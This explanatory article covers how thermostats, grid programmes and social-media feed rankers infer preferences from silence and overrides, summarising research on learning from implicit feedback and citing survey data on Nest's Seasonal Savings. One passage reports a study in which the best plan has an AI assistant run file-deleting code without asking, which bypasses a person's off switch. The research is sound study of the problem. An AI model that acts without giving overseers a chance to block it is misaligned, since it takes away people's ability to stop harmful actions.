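# How background AI systems infer preferences from people who rarely give feedback

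## Background systems and the traces their users leave

A background system is software that keeps making small decisions on people's behalf without waiting for a request. For example, it may lower the heating overnight or decide which of several hundred posts comes first on a phone screen. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), a technical report from the international standards body ISO, covers two kinds of such systems: those embedded in a building, with which people "do not consciously interact", and software agents that tailor something to a user's behaviour without the user's active input.

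To act well, a background system needs to estimate what people want, but people seldom tell it. It therefore relies mostly on traces of their behavior, such as changing a temperature setting or watching a video to the end. Very often, the only trace is that they did nothing. How much anyone can learn from these traces depends on what the system controls, what its makers built it to pursue, what it records and who benefits when it succeeds. These factors differ a good deal between a thermostat, an electricity grid and a social network.

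### A thermostat, a grid programme and a feed

Google's Nest Learning Thermostat can rewrite its own timetable, which is a list of setpoints (a setpoint is the temperature a thermostat tries to reach) and the hours at which they apply. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the device learns from the adjustments people make on the thermostat or in the phone app. It may then change a stored temperature, shift the timing of an event or add a new one. It also draws on the phone's location and on a motion sensor, and uses them to move the start of the night-time temperature or to add energy-saving periods. Google gives the aim as comfort and savings, which on a cold night pull in opposite directions, so the software has to trade one against the other. At least both belong to the same household, which feels the temperature and pays the bill. (A household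 is not one person, of course, and whoever pays may not be whoever is cold.)

The same thermostat can take part in demand response, which means lowering or shifting electricity use when the grid is short of supply, often by controlling appliances remotely. In the Rush Hour Rewards programme, the energy company forecasts a peak during a heat wave or cold snap and sends a scheduled event to every enrolled thermostat. Google's *How Nest thermostats work with Rush Hour Rewards* describes the sequence. The household gets a message the night before a morning event, or at least an hour before an afternoon one, unless users have switched these messages off. On a hot day, the thermostat may cool the house in advance. It shuts the cooling off for stretches during the event and returns to its ordinary schedule afterwards.

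Renew Home, the company that runs Rush Hour Rewards, lists one Californian utility's terms on its page *Southern California Edison*. The utility may credit a customer $75 for joining and up to $50 a year for staying enrolled. In return, the thermostat can adjust the temperature by up to 4°F (about 2.2°C), sometimes more than once a day. Anyone who gets uncomfortable can leave the event by changing the temperature.

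Renew Home's *Learn about Rush Hour Rewards* gives the programme's purpose as reducing energy use and lowering grid costs while keeping people comfortable. Comfort here looks more like a limit on the saving than a goal in its own right. On its *PeakTime Perks* page, the Texas electricity cooperative CoServ argues for enrolling on the grounds that the high price of wholesale power at the peak ends up on all members' future bills, so neighbours who never signed up share the benefit when an enrolled household puts up with a warm living room. The thermostat records the temperatures of each event, which the customer can look up the next day. Somebody must also record when people opt out, because Southern California Edison reserves the right to remove a customer who does so within the first hour of every event in a season.

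A feed ranker only orders posts, but most people have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session, so the order determines much of what they see. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes the steps. The software collects posts from a person's friends, pages and groups, and a lightweight model narrows them to about 500. Further models predict how the person will respond to each post, and a relevance score sets the order. A separate system, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, suggests posts from elsewhere by predicting what the person is likely to be interested in or engage with. The inputs are fine-grained and include how many seconds a person spent on status updates over the past 14 days and how many times in a week they scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts.

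X, the social network that used to be Twitter, publishes ranking code for its feed. In the version of May 2026, X estimates the probability of fifteen actions for each post, among them liking it, replying, dwelling on it, marking it "not interested" and blocking its author. It then adds them up:

Final score = Σ (weight × P(action))

X's algorithm gives positive weights to liking and sharing, and negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting. The weights in use became public on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language news story. Dwelling on a post seems to have been added to the formula later than the other signals. When the company released code as Twitter, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the formula apparently did not predict dwelling, and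 welcomed the omission because people slow down to stare at things they would never choose to share.

It is harder to say whose interest a feed serves than whose interest a thermostat serves. Meta describes the target both as the posts a person will find most valuable and as the posts that person is most likely to engage with, and these are different targets. Meta and X also place advertisements among the posts, which gives them a reason to keep people scrolling. Meta's ranking of a person's feed also depends partly on how that person's reactions are likely to affect the people who write the posts. In a longer account of its ranking, Meta lists a prediction of how far a person's reaction to a page's post will encourage the page's administrator to share more material that the person will value.

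### What counts as feedback

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, such as a bedroom at 64°F above one at 70°F. No sensor measures preferences, so all these systems have to estimate them. Economists often infer preferences from what people choose, a method called revealed preference, which has its own problems.

Explicit feedback is a response a person gives in order to tell the system something, such as an answer to Facebook's survey asking whether a post was "worth your time". Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system records for other reasons and then uses as evidence of preference, such as the time somebody spends looking at a photograph. *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, by Jannach, Lerche and Zanker, also bases the distinction on intention. It defines explicit feedback as a deliberate and unambiguous assessment, and implicit feedback as everything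 a system can exploit that lacks this purpose. It adds that the two form a continuum, which likes illustrate. Meta classes a like as an explicit signal and a view as an implicit one, but somebody who likes a cousin's wedding picture is mostly telling the cousin something, even though the ranking system also uses the like. The paper raises the same doubt about star ratings, which some people use as reminders to themselves.

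An override is a person's manual change to a setting the system chose, such as turning the cooling back up in the middle of a Rush Hour. It usually counts as implicit feedback, since the person wants a cooler room and isn't trying to tell the system anything. But the Nest displays a notice that it is learning from the user's changes, and a user who has read the notice may start making changes to teach the system.

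A default is what happens if the person does nothing. Smart Schedule offers a neat illustration, because its user can pick between two of them. In Automatic mode the thermostat applies its changes and sends a notification afterwards. In Suggestions mode it sends a notification that asks for approval, and the old schedule stands until the user accepts. Ignoring the phone therefore produces a new schedule in one mode and preserves the old one in the other. (People stay with defaults for many reasons besides liking them.)

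Silence is the absence of any recorded response to something the system did, as when a thermostat raises the setpoint at two in the afternoon and nobody touches it. What counts as silence depends partly on what the system can detect. Skipping a post isn't a response in the ordinary sense, but Facebook counts a quick scroll-past as implicit feedback. A thermostat has no comparable way to detect indifference.

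The most commonly used scheme for classifying the behaviours a computer can observe predates feeds in their present form. Douglas Oard and Jinmook Kim devised it, and Kelly and Teevan extended it in *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, a survey of thirty papers. The scheme classifies a behaviour by its purpose and by the smallest thing it can apply to. The purpose may be to examine something (viewing, scrolling, searching), retain it (saving, printing, buying), reference it (quoting, forwarding, linking), annotate it (marking up, rating) or create something new (typing, editing), a category Kelly and Teevan added. The smallest thing may be a segment of a document, a whole object or a class of objects. For example, highlighting a sentence annotates a segment, and subscribing to a journal retains a class. Eighteen of the thirty papers dealt with examining whole objects, because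 selections and viewing times are easy to collect and exist for every item a person opens. Kelly and Teevan warn that an object may stay on the screen for longer than anyone spends examining it, and that the time spent examining it may not reflect interest.

That warning has held up. A long viewing time can mean interest, difficulty understanding or, as Jannach and colleagues also point out, that something else distracted the viewer. But it at least leaves a record to interpret. Every cell of the older scheme describes something a person does, so none covers doing nothing, which is the usual response to a background system.

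### From an effect to a record

A system logs a person's reaction to a change only if several conditions are met. The change has to affect the person, who then has to notice it, judge it unwelcome, know that it can be altered, find the effort worthwhile, and act. The system then has to record the act. If any of these steps fails, the log has no entry and doesn't show which step failed.

A missing override carries no information about what people like if the system's action didn't affect them. For example, a thermostat that lets an empty house warm up affects nobody's comfort. Feeds are more complicated because readers can lose something without seeing it. A reader who stops at the thirtieth post isn't harmed by a dull post in three-hundredth place, but if that post is a close friend's news, the reader has missed it and sees nothing on the screen to object to.

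Users may not notice when a background system acts. During a Rush Hour, a gold gear appears on the thermostat's display and in the app, but the customer has to look to see it. The display may be in another room, and the customer may have turned off the messages months ago. A reader of a ranked feed has even less evidence, because the feed doesn't show the order that the software rejected.

*Judging the change unwelcome.* A break in the chain at this step does reflect an opinion. Someone who notices that the room is two degrees warmer and does not mind has in effect approved of the change, or is at least indifferent to it. Designers who treat silence as satisfaction assume that most chains break at this step.

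People are unlikely to give feedback if they don't know that something can be done. A person in a warm room may blame the air conditioner rather than the utility, or assume that the utility's decision is final. Facebook has buttons to hide a post, snooze its author or ask for less of the same, but Meta notes that some options may not be available to everyone. Readers who have never opened the menu are in much the same position as those who don't have it.

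To give feedback, people have to find the effort worthwhile. Changing a thermostat takes a few seconds, but a Southern California Edison customer who leaves every event within the first hour risks being removed from the programme and losing the annual credit, so a household could dislike all of the summer's events and still sit through most of them. On Facebook, users have to repeat the effort, because "Show less" lowers the ranking of similar posts only temporarily.

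People who decide to act on a problem may not do so in a way the system can detect. Someone who is too hot or cold may open a window, switch on a fan, fetch a jumper or go out. An irritated reader may close the app. Sometimes the person affected is a child or a guest without access to the controls, and the person with access is at work.

A system may not learn from a user's override. According to Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule*, which covers a related feature of Nest thermostats, the device responds readily to changes at first, but after initial learning an adjustment must occur on more than one day to have an effect. This is reasonable, since a single late night should not rewrite the week's schedule, but it means that a deliberate one-time correction changes the room's temperature and not the schedule. Records can also be lost later. On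 the newer model, clearing the weekly schedule also erases the learned temperatures.

A user's contentment is only one of several possible explanations for an empty record. Suppose a utility remotely raises thermostat settings on an August afternoon and nobody in three neighbouring houses overrides the change. The family in the first house is comfortable, and the second house is empty. In the third, someone who has lost patience with the programme sits in front of a fan and puts up with the heat for the bill credit. An engineer who knew this could let the empty house warm further, leave the comfortable one as it is, and allow the third more cooling. But the three logs are identical, so telling the houses apart requires further evidence or an estimate of how often each kind of household leaves no trace.

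## How a learning system interprets a lack of feedback

An engineer who knew how often contented and discontented households stay silent could work out what a silent night is worth as evidence. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is a multiplication:

odds of contentment after the silence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that a person is content divided by the probability that they aren't, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of silence if the person is content divided by the probability of silence if they aren't. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. A ratio below 1 lowers them, which makes silence a sign of discontent, as is normal in dog training but would be unusual for a thermostat.

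### Trainers who praise and trainers who scold

Many dog trainers give plenty of treats and rarely punish. A dog that gets no treat from such a trainer has probably done the wrong thing. If a trainer only scolds, a dog that hears nothing has probably done the right thing. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, turned this observation into a model of how people train software agents.

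In the model, the agent acts and the trainer judges whether the action was right. The trainer gets this judgement wrong with probability ε. The trainer then either responds or stays silent. The symbol μ+ stands for the probability of staying silent after judging an action right, and μ− for the probability of staying silent after judging it wrong. A right action can therefore meet with silence in two ways. The trainer may recognise it and withhold the reward, or may mistake it for an error and withhold the punishment. Adding the two gives the first line below, and the same reasoning for a wrong action gives the second:

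P(silence | right action) = (1−ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ+ + (1−ε)μ−

The probability of silence after a right action minus its probability after a wrong one is (1−2ε)(μ+ − μ−), where ε is the trainer's error rate and μ+ and μ− are the probabilities that the trainer stays silent after actions that seem right and wrong, respectively. If the trainer judges correctly more than half the time, the sign of this difference depends only on which of μ+ and μ− is larger. For example, suppose a trainer misjudges 5% of actions and stays silent after 10% of those that seem right and 90% of those that seem wrong. Silence then has a probability of 0.14 after a right action and 0.86 after a wrong one, so it is about six times as probable after a mistake. If the two silence rates are swapped, it is about six times as probable after a success. If they are equal, the likelihood ratio is 1 and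 the learner should ignore silence.

Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this model. For every situation, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) stores the probability that each available action is the right one. All actions start out equally probable. After each attempt, SABL multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing the trainer's response (or silence) if that action were the right one, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks the most probable action next time. The designer must supply μ+ and μ− in advance.

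I-SABL (the I is for "inferring") estimates the trainer's habit as it goes along. Suppose a few rewards have already made it clear which action is right in one situation. The history of that situation then shows how often this trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions, and I-SABL can use those rates in situations where the trainer has responded less. Formally, it treats μ+ and μ− as unknowns that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and weights each pair of values by how well it fits the history so far. It then scores every candidate action in a situation:

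score = α × (rewards − punishments) + β × (silences)

Here α is a positive weight that depends on the error rate, and β is a weighted average of the log-likelihood ratio for silence over the trainer's possible habits. So β is positive for a trainer who mostly punishes, negative for one who mostly rewards, and near zero for one who does both.

To study how people give feedback, Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase away rats. They sorted the training sessions by whether the person responded to more than half of the right actions and to more than half of the wrong ones. In 125 sessions the trainer was reward-focused, responding mainly to right actions. Another 93 sessions were balanced, 6 were punishment-focused, and 3 were inactive, with few responses of either kind. The researchers had recruited some of these volunteers from online groups about dog training,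 which probably explains why so many focused on rewards. When they ran similar sessions with paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 446 of 519 were balanced and only 59 were reward-focused, so no fixed interpretation of silence would have suited both groups.

Learning the habit paid off. In the second volunteer study, I-SABL competed against a version of SABL that assumed balanced trainers and so ignored silence. I-SABL learned the correct response to all 12 positions in 50% of sessions, and SABL did so in 23%. The two took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the responses right, as one would expect, because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can work out what the silences mean. (Most of the trainers in this study had experience with dogs and favoured rewards, so the test suited I-SABL.)

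Misinterpreting a trainer's silence can be worse than ignoring it. With a simulated trainer who mainly gave rewards, I-SABL needed about 69 steps to identify the task, while the version of SABL that ignored silence needed about 153. A version that assumed the trainer mainly gave punishments failed in most runs because it took silence after a mistake to mean the action was correct.

People who live with a thermostat or a feed are more like punishment-focused trainers. They may object when something goes wrong, but they rarely give praise when it works. This seems to favor background systems. I-SABL identified the task after about 15 explicit responses from a simulated punishment-focused trainer, compared with 54 from a reward-focused one. As the learner improved, the trainer had less to punish, and the learner took the growing silence as confirmation that it was on the right track.

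However, that simulated trainer punished nine errors out of ten. If a household stays silent after 99% of the changes that suit it and 90% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. Such a household is inactive in the classification above. Loftin and colleagues describe that habit as impractical for training and left it out of these simulations because so few volunteers had it, but it is likely to be the most common habit among people who use a background system.

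People's feedback habits also change over time. One volunteer at first rewarded every correct move and ignored mistakes, then switched to rewarding correct moves at random once the dog had improved. This person's silence at first indicated a mistake but later meant very little. I-SABL cannot represent this change because it assumes each trainer has one habit. That simplification was tolerable in the first volunteer study, where about 85% of sessions showed the same habit in both halves. But sessions with a cartoon dog are short, and people keep thermostats for years, so their habits have more time to change.

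### Telling people what silence will mean

A designer could try to set people's habits of staying silent, rather than infer them, by announcing how the system will interpret silence. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried this with 26 volunteers and the video game Pac-Man. The volunteers watched recorded games and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. On average they were silent 30% of the time, even though judging the moves was their only task. A learning program then played 1,000 games, combining the volunteers' judgements with its own experience.

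All the volunteers began with open-ended instructions that did not mention silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups then judged mirror images of the recordings they had already seen, so the moves were equivalent but looked new. The table gives the program's average score over the 1,000 games on two boards.

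| Source of feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People who heard that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People who heard that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher, which knew only one way of winning and marked other good moves as bad. Telling volunteers that silence meant "good" removed more than two thirds of the benefit of a teacher's feedback on board 3, but the opposite instruction made little difference. These scores compare instructions to the volunteers, and the paper doesn't specify how the program counted silence, which matters for explaining the drop. If the program ignored silence, volunteers who believed they could stay quiet about acceptable moves would have given it fewer approvals to learn from.

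A separate analysis held the feedback fixed and varied how the program counted silence. With the judgements that people gave under open-ended instructions, counting silence as "good" worked best on both boards. It also worked better than counting silence as "bad" for the volunteers who had been told that silence would mean "bad". Cederborg and colleagues raise the possibility that people naturally mean silence as approval, but a check that involved no human judgement showed another reason for the result. The program learned more when they marked every recorded move as good than when they marked every one as bad. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves and had won some of them, so the moves were much better than random ones, and any rule that favoured them would help the program learn.

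In terms of Bayes' rule, a move was already likely to be good before anyone stayed silent about it, and the silence may have added little evidence. A thermostat company could easily make the same mistake, because if most of the thermostat's changes are acceptable, a rule that treats silence as approval will usually be right even if the silence carries no information.

### Silence from someone ready to take over

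The strongest case for learning from silence comes from robotics, where a person often supervises a machine and takes over when it does badly. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues developed a method called Expert Intervention Learning and tested it on a one-tenth-scale car. The car drives itself while an expert watches. If it heads for a wall, the expert steers it to safety and then hands back control.

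After each drive, the method sorts what happened into three groups. It labels the last stretch before the expert took over "bad", which in the tests was the final 15 steps, or about three metres of driving. It labels everything the car did before that stretch "good enough", because the expert did not intervene. It treats the expert's own steering as an example to copy.

The method then turns the labels into constraints on a function Q, which scores each action in a given state, with higher scores being worse. Good-enough actions must satisfy Q ≤ B, where B is a fixed threshold, and bad ones must satisfy Q > B. In states where the expert was steering, the expert's action must have a lower Q than any alternative. The computer adjusts Q to reduce the total amount by which it violates these constraints across all the drives so far. The car then drives again using the action with the lowest Q,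 and the cycle repeats. Because of the threshold, the method treats the expert's inaction as evidence only that an action was acceptable, not that it was the best one available.

Spencer and colleagues tested their method on a sharp right-hand corner against HG-DAgger, which learns only from the takeovers and discards the rest. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions from half as much driving (560 samples against 1,120), but it weaved along the track, and its steering was about 60% jerkier. This is because takeovers are jerky, and a system that learns only from them has none of the examples of ordinary good driving that uneventful stretches supply. A thermostat that learned only from overrides would have the same problem, since overrides tend to come on nights when something has gone wrong.

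All of this assumes that the expert takes over as soon as the car leaves the region of acceptable behaviour and never before. To do that, the expert must watch the whole time, be able to tell good driving from bad, and have the controls to hand. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that this takes alertness. In their simulations, the car failed to learn when the expert was too tolerant and almost never stepped in.

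An expert who is attentive but inconsistent causes a subtler problem. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, used a simulated racing-game expert that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. As a result, some bad states were labelled "good enough" and some good ones "bad". The method learned quickly at first, then levelled off below the performance it would otherwise have reached. The researchers suggest that a human novice might have a similar effect.

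Real supervisors don't follow the rule very closely. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for 24 runs in total. The researchers used a separate, fully trained policy to judge the robot's behaviour at each moment. By that measure, the robot's current action was about as good when people took over as when they didn't, but people tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress for a while or had slipped backwards.

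Even this pattern predicts takeovers only loosely. On held-out test data, a rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of the takeovers, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. Random guessing at the overall takeover rate scored 8.4% on both measures. Participants let most of the moments the rule flagged pass without taking over, even though they already knew how to operate robots remotely and supervising this one was their whole task.

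Expert Intervention Learning treats a supervisor's silence as approval up to a fixed point before the takeover. If the supervisor waits to see whether a stalled robot will recover, some of the stall may count as good behaviour. With household overrides, it is even harder to tell when the problem began. Someone who turns the heating up at nine o'clock may have been cold since seven, and nobody may have been home before then. The designer has to choose how much of the time before a correction to count as bad behaviour. Spencer and colleagues based their choice on how far ahead the car's software planned, but a thermostat has no equivalent planning period.

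The corrections were noisy as well. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that after a human correction, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to finish the task as it would have after the best available action. When people demonstrated a task from start to finish, the figure was 1.91. In 30% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from its goal than before. An intervention is therefore better evidence that something was wrong than of what the right action was. The researchers' proposed learning method treats a correction as a hint about where to explore and lets the robot settle on an action better than the correction. Similarly, someone who is cold and turns the thermostat up to 80°F probably does not want the room to stay at 80°F.

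### The alternatives a silent person had

Doing nothing is informative to the extent that the person could have done something else. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make this explicit by treating many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options. When a robot is running and a person can switch it off, the set has two members, "off" and "do nothing". Switching off leads to a future in which the robot stays where it is, and doing nothing leads to one in which it carries on. The person picks the better future more often than not:

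P(do nothing) = exp(β·r(carry on)) / [exp(β·r(carry on)) + exp(β·r(stop))]

Here r is the value of each future to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one (it is unrelated to the β in I-SABL). When β is 1, a person does nothing 73% of the time if carrying on is one unit better for them than the alternative, and 27% of the time if it is one unit worse. The likelihood ratio is about 2.7, so silence would be decent evidence that carrying on is better for them.

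The formula assumes that the system knows which options the person has, and Jeon and colleagues warn that these are easy to get wrong because nobody observes them. Someone who doesn't know that the thermostat allows overrides, or who hasn't noticed the change, can only do nothing. The probability of doing nothing is then 1 whatever the person would prefer, and the likelihood ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.

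A system can also infer preferences from the state of a room that people have been using. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a room but whose instructions don't mention the vase in the middle. Alice has been walking around the room, and the vase is still intact. The paper's algorithm considers the routes she could have taken under different preferences. An intact vase is more probable if she minds breaking vases, so the algorithm sends the robot around it. This inference becomes stronger the longer the algorithm assumes Alice has been in the room.

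The researchers then moved the vase to a corner that Alice had no reason to visit. The algorithm now found no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. The inference was sound, since an object that nobody goes near will survive whether or not anybody values it. When the researchers withheld Alice's starting point, the algorithm had to consider routes that passed close to the vase, and the robot avoided it. Shah and colleagues note that uncertainty improved the result here, but it did so because the algorithm considered chances to break the vase that Alice may never have had. The simulated rooms were small and the algorithm knew exactly how they worked, so the reasoning is easy to follow, but how well it would work in a real house remains unknown.

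The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, shows how much an AI assistant could learn from an ideal observer's silence. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) summarises the original game before modifying it. In the original, an assistant and a person receive the same payoff from some action, but only the person knows what the payoff is. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and give the person a chance to block the action. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6. Acting at once then brings −1 on average, and switching off brings 0. If the assistant waits, a rational person permits the action when it is worth +4 and blocks it when it is worth −6, so the average is 2. Waiting is the best policy because, when the person is fully informed, the lack of an objection proves that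 the action is good.

Garber and colleagues drop the assumption that the person knows everything. In their main example, an assistant has some code that will delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and blocking the code is worth 0.

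| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. A person on version 1.0 should block the code, because +3 and −5 average to −1. A person on version 2.0 should let it run, because −1 and +5 average to +2. If the code is legacy code, the person therefore blocks it on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. The lack of an objection then always goes with the worse outcome, even though the person has reasoned perfectly.

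The best joint plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to wait only when the code is modern, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.75. Garber and colleagues find this worrying because the assistant is bypassing the off switch. The example also shows that how much a system can learn from a person's silence depends on what that person can see. A customer who sits through a demand response event knows how warm the living room got, but probably not how much electricity the event saved, so the silence is at best evidence of how the customer felt about the warmth.

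### Adding noticing to the calculation

None of these models separately accounts for whether the person notices what the system does. In them, the trainer watches every move and the supervisor watches the robot. Users of a background system mostly aren't watching, and including that in the calculation changes the result a great deal.

Suppose that a thermostat starts letting houses get cooler at night, and that 80% of homes are content with the change. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Contented homes never override it. Discontented homes notice the change with probability 0.3, and those that notice override it with probability 0.5. A discontented home therefore overrides with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and stays silent with probability 0.85. After one silent night, the probability that a home is content is

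0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85) = 0.825

One silent night has raised the probability that the home is contented from 80% to 82.5%. If all discontented homes had noticed, and still had an even chance of acting, it would have risen to 88.9%. An override would be far more informative than silence, because contented homes never override in this example, so a single one would lower the probability to zero.

A system can multiply the evidence from successive nights without feedback only if each night gives people in a discontented home a new chance to notice, regardless of what happened on the nights before. If so, waiting can make up for weak evidence. The likelihood ratio for one night is 1/0.85, or about 1.18, and multiplying the ratios for thirty nights gives about 131, which raises the probability of contentment to 99.8%.

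Suppose instead that 70% of discontented homes never notice the change, while the other 30% notice it every night and override with probability 0.5 each time. On the first night, 15% of discontented homes still override, as before. But the homes that notice will soon override at least once and leave the silent group. Almost all the discontented homes left in it will never notice the change, so further silence provides almost no new evidence about whether a home is content.

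| Silent nights in a row | Probability of contentment if noticing is a fresh chance each night | Probability of contentment if 70% of discontented homes never notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 84.9% |
| 10 | 95.3% | 85.1% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 85.1% |

In the right-hand column, even ten years of silence would leave the figure at 85.1%, because the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the share of discontented homes that don't notice, which here is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A company that used the left-hand column by mistake would think about one silent home in 500 was discontented, when about one in seven actually was.

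Real homes probably fall somewhere between the two cases, but many are likely to be closer to the second, because people tend to miss a change for lasting reasons, such as muted messages or a display in another room. Repeated evidence is also a problem with explicit feedback. Cederborg and colleagues used a method that treats each judgement of a move as independent, but they concede that a teacher who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again.

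Silence alone can't show which column applies, because a single home could record thirty nights with no overrides in either case. Such a record has a probability of about 80% in the first case and 94% in the second, so it favours the second very slightly. Even that depends on the assumption that 80% of homes are content. If 94% were content in the first case, a silent month would be equally likely in both.

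Pooling the records of many homes doesn't solve the problem either. In the second case, 6% of homes are both discontented and aware, and nearly all of them override within a couple of weeks. The other 94% stay silent indefinitely. In this example, that 94% is made up of 80% content and 14% unaware. The company would see the same records every night if it were 94% content and none unaware, or 50% content and 44% unaware, because content and unaware homes both always stay silent. The timing of the overrides does help show whether homes get a fresh chance to notice each night, since overrides would then trickle in over several weeks, whereas otherwise half of the homes that ever override would do so on the first night. But this timing doesn't resolve the uncertainty about the homes that never override.

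I-SABL avoided this difficulty because its trainers gave explicit rewards and punishments as well as staying silent. Those responses established which actions were right in some situations, so the algorithm could count how often the trainer had been silent after right and wrong actions. A thermostat that receives only overrides and silence doesn't allow the same comparison, because no group of homes is known to be content. The company needs other evidence to identify such a group, which it could get, for example, by asking some of the silent households or by making a change that everyone would notice.

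## Whether people notice what an automatic system does

The 30% noticing rate in the last example was made up. Measuring a real rate requires making a gradual change in many homes and then asking the residents whether they noticed. Energy Trust of Oregon, which runs energy-saving programmes for customers of several utilities, did this in 2016 and 2017 with a Nest feature called Seasonal Savings.

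### A change small enough to miss

Over about three weeks early in the winter or summer, Seasonal Savings adjusts a thermostat's schedule to heat to a slightly lower temperature or cool to a slightly higher one. According to Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings*, each day's change is a fraction of a degree, and the changes typically add up to about 2°F (1.1°C). On older models in winter, the software looks for savings first at night, then when people are regularly out, and last when they are at home.

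Google tells users that they "may never even notice". *Evaluating the Nest Learning Thermostat* (Park, 2017), a report that Nest commissioned from the Behavioural Insights Team, describes cuts made overnight and at other times when "the user is deemed unlikely to notice". The cuts are therefore designed so that few users notice them.

Users are told about the feature, though. It starts only after somebody accepts an invitation on the thermostat or in the app. While it runs, the display shows a gear with a leaf in it, and the app puts a gold ring around every temperature that has changed. Users get a message when it ends.

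The feature also reduces or stops its changes when someone intervenes. In Google's example, a user who turns the heating back up after a 2°F cut gets subtler changes the following week. On the newest model, if a user edits a stored temperature, the feature stops adjusting that temperature. Park describes a stricter version, in which any interaction ends the reductions. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) reports the effect in a trial on the company's own beta testers. The average scheduled temperature fell by 1.74°F in the 262 homes where nobody made an adjustment while the feature was running, and by 0.97°F in the 106 where somebody did.

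After the newest model lowers the heating target, it waits until the house has actually been at the new temperature before lowering the target again, so a warm spell with the heating off doesn't count as acceptance. This is a sensible safeguard, but it only shows that the house got cooler, and everyone in it may have been asleep. If nobody intervenes, the model can make further cuts, so how far the schedule moves depends partly on whether anyone notices.

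### What households in Oregon reported

Energy Trust of Oregon's *Nest Thermostat Seasonal Savings Pilot Evaluation* (2017) describes a randomised encouragement design. The organisers randomly assigned thermostats to a control group or to a group whose eligible members would be invited to use an energy-saving feature. People who accept such a feature may differ from those who decline it, so the evaluators compared the two whole groups and then divided the difference by the share of the invited group that had opted in. For example, if the invited group used 3% less overall than the control group and half of it had opted in, the saving per participant would be 6%.

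About four in five invited households accepted. The feature cut the running time of their cooling by 0.81% in summer and of their heating by 4.75% in winter, so they could have noticed a change at least in winter.

After each season, Nest emailed participants a survey that the evaluators had written.

| | Summer 2016 | Winter 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who completed the survey | 155 (7.0%) | 245 (4.8%) |
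| Recalled enabling the feature | 78% | 79% |
| Number who recalled enabling it, and so got the questions below | 121 | 194 |
| Noticed a change in temperature | 58% | 55% |
| Overrode some or all of the changes | 54% | 58% |
| Felt less comfortable | 33% | 34% |
| Felt more comfortable | 8% | 8% |

More than half of the respondents said they had noticed the feature's small adjustments, although the evaluators describe the theory behind it as being that occupants cannot perceive them. Of those who noticed, around six in ten found their homes less comfortable, and 70% in summer and 79% in winter overrode at least some of the settings.

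The true noticing rate could be quite different from 55%. About a fifth of respondents didn't remember enabling the feature (a partner or housemate may have done it), and the survey didn't ask them whether they had noticed anything. If none of them had, the rate would fall to about 44%. Over 90% of participants never replied, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to reply. The question may also have suggested a change to people, because it came just after a reminder that they had turned on a feature that alters the temperature. The control group wasn't asked the question, so it is unknown how many people would report a change in a winter when their schedule stayed the same.

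Nest's own trial had a much more favorable result, with only 9% of the 183 people who replied saying they were less comfortable with the new schedule. But the respondents were beta testers who had volunteered to try new features. Many had also already corrected the schedule to their liking, whereas the Oregon survey covered the changes themselves.

The Oregon answers also show that overrides are a poor measure of whether people noticed. Roughly a third of the people who noticed nothing (18 of 51 in summer and 30 of 88 in winter) reported overriding the settings. Some would presumably have made those adjustments anyway, and others may have felt cold without suspecting that the schedule had changed. Between a fifth and a third of those who did notice left the settings alone.

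The dropout rate would have been an even more misleading measure of satisfaction. Fewer than 5% of participants dropped out of the feature, but a third of the respondents who remembered joining said it had made their homes less comfortable.

Many people who did not accept the invitation had not decided to decline it. When surveyed, 53% of this group in summer and 68% in winter did not recall opting out, and three of the 43 summer respondents thought they had signed up.

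### How slowly a room has to drift

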